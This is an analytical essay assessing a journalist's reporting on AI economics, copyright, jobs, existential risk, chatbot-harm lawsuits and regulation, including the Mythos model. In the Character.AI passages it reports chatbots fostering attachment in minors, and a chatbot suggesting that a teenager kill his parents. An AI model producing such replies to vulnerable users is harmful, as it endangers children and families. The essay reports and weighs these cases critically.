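Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety specialists who published a report on the subject the same month as Krietzberg's article, argue that appeals to an AI arms race will push regulators to accept more risk of radiation exposure without a proven public benefit. They also see a conflict of interest when an AI company invests in the nuclear firm that is to supply it with power. Neither opposes nuclear power. In remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, Guerra told an interviewer that it is safe "because we make it safe", through licensing and learning from mistakes.

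Advocates of deregulation reply that so few reactors exist because regulators are overcautious, while other experts blame the expense of financing them. Even if the advocates are right, a faster regulator would need enough staff to do the work. More than 400 staff had left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since Donald Trump took office, according to Techdirt's *DOGE Goes Nuclear*, which republished ProPublica's reporting. The agency had hired nearly 60 people in the administration's first year, compared with nearly 350 in Joe Biden's last year in office. Those numbers make the experts' warning fairly persuasive for new reactors, but less so for agreements that only keep existing plants running.

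### Who pays for training data

Krietzberg has also objected that AI companies did not pay for the writing and art they trained on. In the basic income essay, he wrote that he would trust the companies more if they had begun by "actually paying artists and writers" for what they had scraped from the internet. Two months later, Marcus complained on the podcast that companies called for a universal basic income while refusing to pay for licenses.

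Marcus suggested to Krietzberg that AI companies could license their training data, as music services license songs. Around 2000 the file-sharing service Napster let people copy music for free, until courts insisted on licenses. Listeners now pay a monthly fee for almost any song, and musicians get something, though less than before. Marcus said AI companies were already negotiating licenses behind the scenes. Krietzberg's own figures supported this, since OpenAI's planned 2024 training budget of $800 million included data licensing deals. Krietzberg did not put the companies' side to Marcus, and instead summed up Silicon Valley's attitude as "anything out there is mine for the taking".

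AI companies' legal defense is fair use, which in American law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. The companies argue that a model learns patterns from books to write new text and does not resell the books. Napster is a poor comparison on this point because its users got copies of the actual songs.

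Two federal judges in California accepted much of the fair use defense in June 2025. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case about Llama, but only because the authors suing it had made the wrong arguments. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Earlier that year, another federal judge had rejected the same defense from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' material to build a rival legal research tool. Trial court rulings like these do not bind other judges.

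The law has partly supported Krietzberg's complaint, mostly over how companies got the books. But his complaint was ethical, and a company can win on fair use without having paid writers anything. In August 2025 he debated with two Puck colleagues whether consumers or the courts would fight back against AI in Hollywood, publishing and music.

### The basic income study

The study behind the July 2024 essay was the largest of its kind in the United States. OpenResearch, a lab to which Altman had given $14 million, paid 1,000 lower-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Krietzberg reported that the recipients worked about 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the control group, and that their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower. The study paid them $11,400 a year more than the control group, so their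 other income was lower by roughly 13 cents for each extra dollar, and their total income was about $9,900 a year higher.

*As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (Ludden, 2024) reports that recipients spent most of the money on basics such as food, rent and transportation. Stress and food insecurity fell a good deal at first, but the improvement faded after the first year. The researchers concluded that their results "provide support for both sides".

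Krietzberg's main objection was the cost of extending the payments to everyone. He multiplied 336 million people by $12,000 a year and got roughly $4 trillion, not far below the $4.5 trillion the federal government collected in 2023. The multiplication is correct, but it gives the gross cost, and most people would pay some of their own basic income back in tax. If one person earns $20,000 and another earns $180,000, a 12% tax raises $24,000, enough to pay each of them $12,000. The poorer person pays $2,400 in tax and gains $9,600 overall, while the richer person pays $21,600 and loses $9,600. The gross cost is $24,000, but only $9,600 moves from the richer person to the poorer one.

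A basic income would still require much higher taxes, as the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the passage Krietzberg quoted, and higher tax rates can discourage work. But the $4 trillion figure overstates how much worse off taxpayers as a group would be.

In his other argument, Krietzberg asked who would buy what the companies were selling if AGI took everyone's job and people lived on $1,000 a month. "It doesn't work," he wrote. But it can work if the government redistributes some of the owners' income. Suppose machines produce $100 worth of goods and nobody earns a wage. The government taxes the owners $60 and gives it to everyone else, who spend it on the goods, and the owners spend or invest the other $40. The companies then sell everything they make. A basic income could also rise above $1,000 a month, the amount in the study, if machines made the economy much richer.

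His argument was stronger when he asked who would make the companies pay. People without wages could no longer strike, and he worried about what would happen if a few companies decided to withhold the money. The question is political and can't be answered with arithmetic or the OpenResearch study. The study's participants lived in an economy full of jobs, so it measured how extra cash affects people who can work, not how people would live if there were no work to find.

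Krietzberg also wrote that Silicon Valley's push for basic income was based on "pseudoscience" about AGI. This is too sweeping, because Altman also gave reducing poverty as a reason when he proposed the study in 2016, and Ludden notes that the idea's earlier supporters included Milton Friedman and Martin Luther King Jr., whose arguments did not depend on AGI.

### Jobs before AGI

The essay treated job loss as a consequence of AGI, which Krietzberg did not expect soon. But AI could take some jobs long before it could take all of them. The best data on this come from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026, and sorted occupations by how much of their work an LLM could do.

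They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. That left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them.

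Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Other researchers dispute the link to AI. Brookings, a think tank, reviewed the evidence and found it inconclusive. It cited one study in which job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. This is a good reply, but it does not rule out every other cause.

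Krietzberg's suspicion of executives who predict mass unemployment fits the overall figures well. Companies that blame AI for layoffs also deserve some suspicion. Brookings observes that it looks better for a chief executive to blame AI than to admit hiring too many people after the pandemic, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that some layoffs appear to free up cash for AI investment. But young workers may already be in trouble, which a reader would have missed if they concluded from his essay that jobs were safe until AGI arrived.

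By September 2025, Krietzberg was covering proposals that did not depend on AGI. He interviewed Senator Mark Kelly about a plan for AI companies to pay into a federal fund for infrastructure and worker retraining. A related idea, a sovereign wealth fund financed by AI companies, has since won support in both parties, according to Platformer. If Congress passed either, that would partly answer his 2024 question about whether anyone would require these companies to share their profits.

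## Safety, harm and regulation

Krietzberg first spoke to Gary Marcus around May 2023, when Marcus and Sam Altman both called for AI regulation at a Senate hearing. Two weeks later, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives also signed it, Michigan Public (2023) reported. Such warnings concern existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Krietzberg has given more attention to present harms, such as deepfakes, bias or injury to vulnerable users.

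### Extinction warnings

On his September 2024 podcast with Marcus, Krietzberg associated existential risk with "a lot of kind of pseudoscience". He mentioned p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that machines will kill everyone, and Marcus said his own was very low. Marcus found it strange that some people with estimates near 50% ran companies that might cause the catastrophe. He called their warnings "a form of hype", because claiming that a product could end humanity also implies that it is powerful. Krietzberg took much the same view of executives' warnings in his April 2026 article.

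This is a good reason to discount what executives say, but it doesn't disprove the risk. Many of the people who signed the 2023 statement had no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had recently left Google. The organizers also counted philosophers, pandemic scientists and climate scientists among their supporters, according to InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*. They may all be wrong, and a climate scientist has no special knowledge of AI, but marketing doesn't explain why they signed.

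Later in the podcast, Marcus said people should view AI companies "like cigarette companies", which played down the dangers of smoking. He also complained that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of AI. Both accusations can be true if executives talk freely about distant catastrophes, for which nobody can sue them yet, and say much less about biased hiring software or bad medical advice. A reporter can check whether a company does this by looking at how it responds to a bill or lawsuit about its existing products.

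People who worry about extinction often argue that even a small probability matters. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is, on average, as bad as 80 million certain deaths. Krietzberg's word "pseudoscience" points to a real weakness in this argument, since nobody can reliably estimate the probability. At 0.001%, the same calculation gives 80,000 deaths. But this uncertainty doesn't show that the probability is negligible.

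Krietzberg also raised the concern that lawmakers would neglect "active harms" and instead regulate an AGI that might never arrive. Marcus wanted them to deal with current harms first and also set up a framework for more capable systems, which would include sharing information about dangerous incidents with other countries. He called the present "a dress rehearsal". A legislature with time for only one AI bill would have to choose between these goals, but some measures serve both. Testing a model before release, for example, can show whether it discriminates and whether it helps with cyberattacks.

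He was fair to people who want to pause AI, pointing out that many of them worry about present harms for which victims have no redress. Marcus knew of no research so deadly that he would stop it, but he could see a case for holding back products until their makers showed that the benefits outweighed the risks, as drug companies must.

Krietzberg then wondered whether reliable AI would be a good thing. He said that people who know chatbots make mistakes currently have a "backstop", because they don't trust them. Marcus replied that he would love to see trustworthy AI tutors and doctors. Krietzberg's question deserved a longer discussion. It is close to a worry of the people he calls doomers, that society will hand more and more decisions to systems nobody checks.

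### Control of OpenAI

On the same podcast, Krietzberg complained that Altman could release whatever model he chose, whatever harm it might do, and that everyone else would "just have to kind of deal with that". OpenAI's board had tried to exercise some control in November 2023 by firing Altman, but the company officially reinstated him two weeks later with a new initial board (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*). In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", while Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI (Fortune, 2024).

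Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, sued Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024 over its change from a charity-backed laboratory into a business. "It's not OK to steal a charity," Musk said, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) reported that a judge had declined in March 2025 to block the conversion immediately. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether anyone had stolen a charity, and the judge adopted its finding the same morning, according to *Musk v. Altman* (2026).

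Six days before the verdict, Krietzberg called OpenAI a "(former) nonprofit" in *The Hidden Layer*. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had let employees sell up to $30 million of shares each, and asked whether they had joined for AGI or "the equity". He also asked how much faith they could have in OpenAI if they sold before its shares were publicly traded. The sales are weak evidence about their faith, since an optimist whose entire fortune is in one company has a good reason to sell some shares.

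### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Krietzberg's *Character AI sued following teen suicide* (October 2024) covers a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide. In his last months he became attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to characters powered by LLMs. He knew the chatbot's replies were not real. Garcia accused the company, its founders and Google of knowingly marketing a "predatory" chatbot.

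Krietzberg did not blame only the software, noting that the boy had mental health problems and access to a gun. The suit, as he read it, did not claim that the chatbot had encouraged the boy to kill himself. He was more concerned with the chatbot's design. The suit accused Character.AI of "anthropomorphizing by design", or deliberately making its software seem human, and Krietzberg had often criticized chatbots for using personal pronouns and appearing to think before they reply. According to the suit, one "therapist" character on the platform had been in more than 27 million chats. Krietzberg called the case a good example of "active harms, as opposed to hypothetical risks".

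A Texas mother filed a second suit that December. According to the complaint, her 17-year-old son, who has autism, lost 20 pounds in a few months and became isolated and violent after he started using the app, and a chatbot suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response to their rules. When Krietzberg asked Character.AI for comment, a spokesperson referred him to the safety features it had announced in October. Krietzberg also tried the app, and in *Character.AI sued for mental health decline in young users* he described a banner above each chat stating that everything the characters say is made up. He found it easy to ignore because the chatbot below it was designed to act like a person.

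The screenshots in the second suit are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but the family's lawyers chose them, and screenshots can't show how the boy would have fared without the app. Krietzberg attributed the allegations carefully in both articles. Still, the day after Garcia filed her suit, he wrote that the harm from mistaking what AI is "seems very clear". He asks for more evidence than that when a company claims its product works. A lower standard is defensible when the users are children, because an unnecessary safety feature does much less harm than a missing one, but he did not explain why he was using it.

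He correctly expected more suits with similar allegations. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes later cases and new protections for users under 18, such as a notice to adolescents who have spent more than an hour on the platform. A Google spokesman told the journal that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

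The December issue also covered a suit by the family of a man whose Tesla hit a fire truck while Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was on. The family blamed Tesla's "fraudulent misrepresentation" of the system, while Tesla blamed the driver's negligence. More than a dozen similar cases were under way, and Krietzberg thought that "Musk's constant hype" had led drivers to trust the technology too much. This connects his skepticism about marketing with his concern about safety, because exaggerated claims can cost investors money but can do much worse harm to drivers and lonely teenagers.

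Krietzberg tested the therapy chatbot Ash in September 2025. His reporting on Character.AI had relied mostly on court documents, but this time he had complete conversations. The psychiatrist who received them could look for mistakes that a layman would miss, such as a reply that sounds kind but encourages an unhealthy belief.

The test was better suited to finding common faults than rare ones. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 1,000, a tester who has 20 conversations has only about a 2% chance of seeing one, but a service that handles 100,000 conversations a day would produce about 100. Krietzberg was also not in crisis when he used Ash, and a chatbot that gives a healthy adult sensible advice about a friend may do badly with someone who is suicidal or delusional. A company could test for that with simulated patients before release and monitor real conversations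 afterward, with users' consent.

A fair test would also compare Ash with what its users would otherwise have, which for some is a human therapist and for others is ChatGPT or no help at all. Marcus had said on the podcast that he liked the idea of an AI doctor because many people cannot easily see a human one, but he feared that companies would oversell poor versions and leave people unwilling to trust a good one later.

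Krietzberg covered deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, more briefly. In August 2024, three months before the US election, he wrote for The Deep View about a CivAI program that could make a deepfake of a person in under five seconds. In February 2025, he wrote about a study in which most people could not identify deepfakes. Neither the program nor the study shows that deepfakes changed any votes. Marcus told him that a deepfake had briefly moved the American stock market, and complained that nobody was discussing AI policy with the election two months away.

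### State, federal and European rules

Krietzberg asked Marcus about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to assess the risks of their models and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits, before releasing them. According to the California State Assembly, the bill would also have created a state board to oversee the most advanced models and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Krietzberg called the reaction to the bill a "perfect example" of why regulation would be difficult, citing the millions of dollars spent lobbying against it. Marcus said the supposed conflict between regulation and innovation was "a lie", since drug companies and carmakers innovate under strict rules.

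The bill is an awkward example for someone who puts present harms first, because it was mainly about catastrophes and would have done little for the families suing Character.AI or people depicted in deepfakes. Krietzberg objected to the lobbying against it but did not ask Marcus whether it addressed the right risks.

SB 1047's opponents also had better arguments than Marcus allowed. Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, objected that unelected officials would write vague safety guidelines and that developers would be liable for crimes other people committed with their models. The second objection is strongest for open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall or monitor after release. Defenders of the bill could answer that a duty to take reasonable care does not require developers to prevent every crime. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill,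 though he agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. That concern is also a problem for Krietzberg's evidence test, because regulators who wait for proof that a model is dangerous may not get it until the disaster they wanted to prevent has happened.

OpenAI had said such rules should be federal. Marcus called that a bogus argument, because Congress could always override a state law later. The dispute returned in 2025 with a provision in President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for five to ten years. In July, Krietzberg called its removal, which 99 senators supported, "a shocking twist". He quoted Adam Thierer, the analyst who first proposed such a moratorium, calling the reversal a "major turning point". Supporters of a moratorium argue that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules, which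 startups can afford less easily than Google. That is a reasonable argument for a single national law, but the provision would have restrained the states without creating one.

The title of Krietzberg's article, "The A.I. Moratorium War Is Just Beginning…", was a good forecast. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Krietzberg also followed the European Union's AI Act, which Marcus had called "a great start". In his February 2025 issue for The Deep View, he reported that the Act was entering into force that week. It had legally entered into force the previous August, and only its first bans took effect that week. Business Today (2026) reported that European authorities began broader enforcement on August 2, 2026, including rules on chatbots and synthetic media.

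In May 2026 Krietzberg reported on a Missouri bill that would require businesses to disclose their use of companion chatbots and would deny AI systems legal personhood. He left open whether it was good policy. His own experience with Character.AI suggests that disclosure rules, though popular, may not achieve much. He had already found the company's disclaimer easy to ignore, and Sewell Setzer had known that he was talking to software. A law that changed how such products behave with children would probably protect them better than another disclaimer.

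### The Mythos article

That Missouri item appeared in the same issue as "Trump's Mythos Panic Attack", Krietzberg's article about an apparent change of policy at the White House. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public, partly because of its reported ability to find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to a program's developer. The Trump administration had spent a year removing restrictions on AI, but economic adviser Kevin Hassett was now suggesting that new models might need approval before release, much as drugs do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a step change" in one model's power. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then promised to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". A spokesperson told Krietzberg that talk of an executive order was speculative.

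Krietzberg asked four people outside the government what had happened. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said the departure of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had left factions competing for influence. He also thought banks had come to the White House worried about Mythos "and a panic began". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed about the banks but thought warnings from National Security Agency analysts had also mattered. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, said officials had started to see AI as a national security issue instead of a commercial one.

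The account from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI fits less well with the others. He had heard two or three months earlier that the White House was moving toward his side, with much of the momentum from Vice President J.D. Vance's office. If so, the shift probably began before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the model accelerated it. Steinhauser and Leahy want stricter rules and so have a reason to see a deep change of mind, while Kovacevich represents an industry that would prefer a passing panic. Krietzberg gave each person's affiliation and did not choose between their accounts. He thought genuine concern and political expediency were both plausible, as polls showed widespread distrust of AI.

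He was more definite about the model, writing that Mythos "is, by all accounts, an extremely capable model" that had unnerved some of the people who worked with it. Yet in the same issue he called it "ostensibly too powerful to release" and referred to its "alleged ability" to find zero-days. He evidently accepted that Mythos was powerful, but did not yet accept Anthropic's account of how dangerous it was. None of the four people he quoted had tested it, and he usually wants stronger evidence than "by all accounts" for a claim about what a model can do.

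Krietzberg wrote that the world was clearly "not prepared" for what AI meant for cybersecurity after Google reported what it believed was the first case of an attacker using a zero-day found with AI. The attacker was trying to get around two-factor authentication, and Google stopped the planned mass attack. Krietzberg's emphasis had changed considerably since October 2024, when he contrasted active harms with hypothetical risks. AI-assisted hacking had moved from hypothetical toward active in about a year and a half, so a risk's being hypothetical is little guide to how long governments have to prepare for it.

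Krietzberg plainly favors more oversight in the article, though he does not endorse a specific rule. He described Trump's earlier approach as an "anything-goes policy" and wrote that the administration's AI plan could have come from the industry's lobbyists. The approval process Hassett suggested resembles what Marcus had recommended on the podcast, but it faces serious objections. A drug company can run a trial for each use it wants approved, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so regulators would struggle to weigh its benefits against its risks. Delay also weakens security, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before criminals find them.

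Krietzberg's own reporting raises another objection. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year, and the White House was now trying to repair relations with the company. A government that can refuse to approve dangerous models could also use that power against a company it dislikes. Published criteria and an independent agency would reduce that risk, but the arrangement Krietzberg reported in May fell well short of both. Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind had agreed to voluntary testing by a federal center, but few details were available, and the government had already taken down the web page announcing the agreement.
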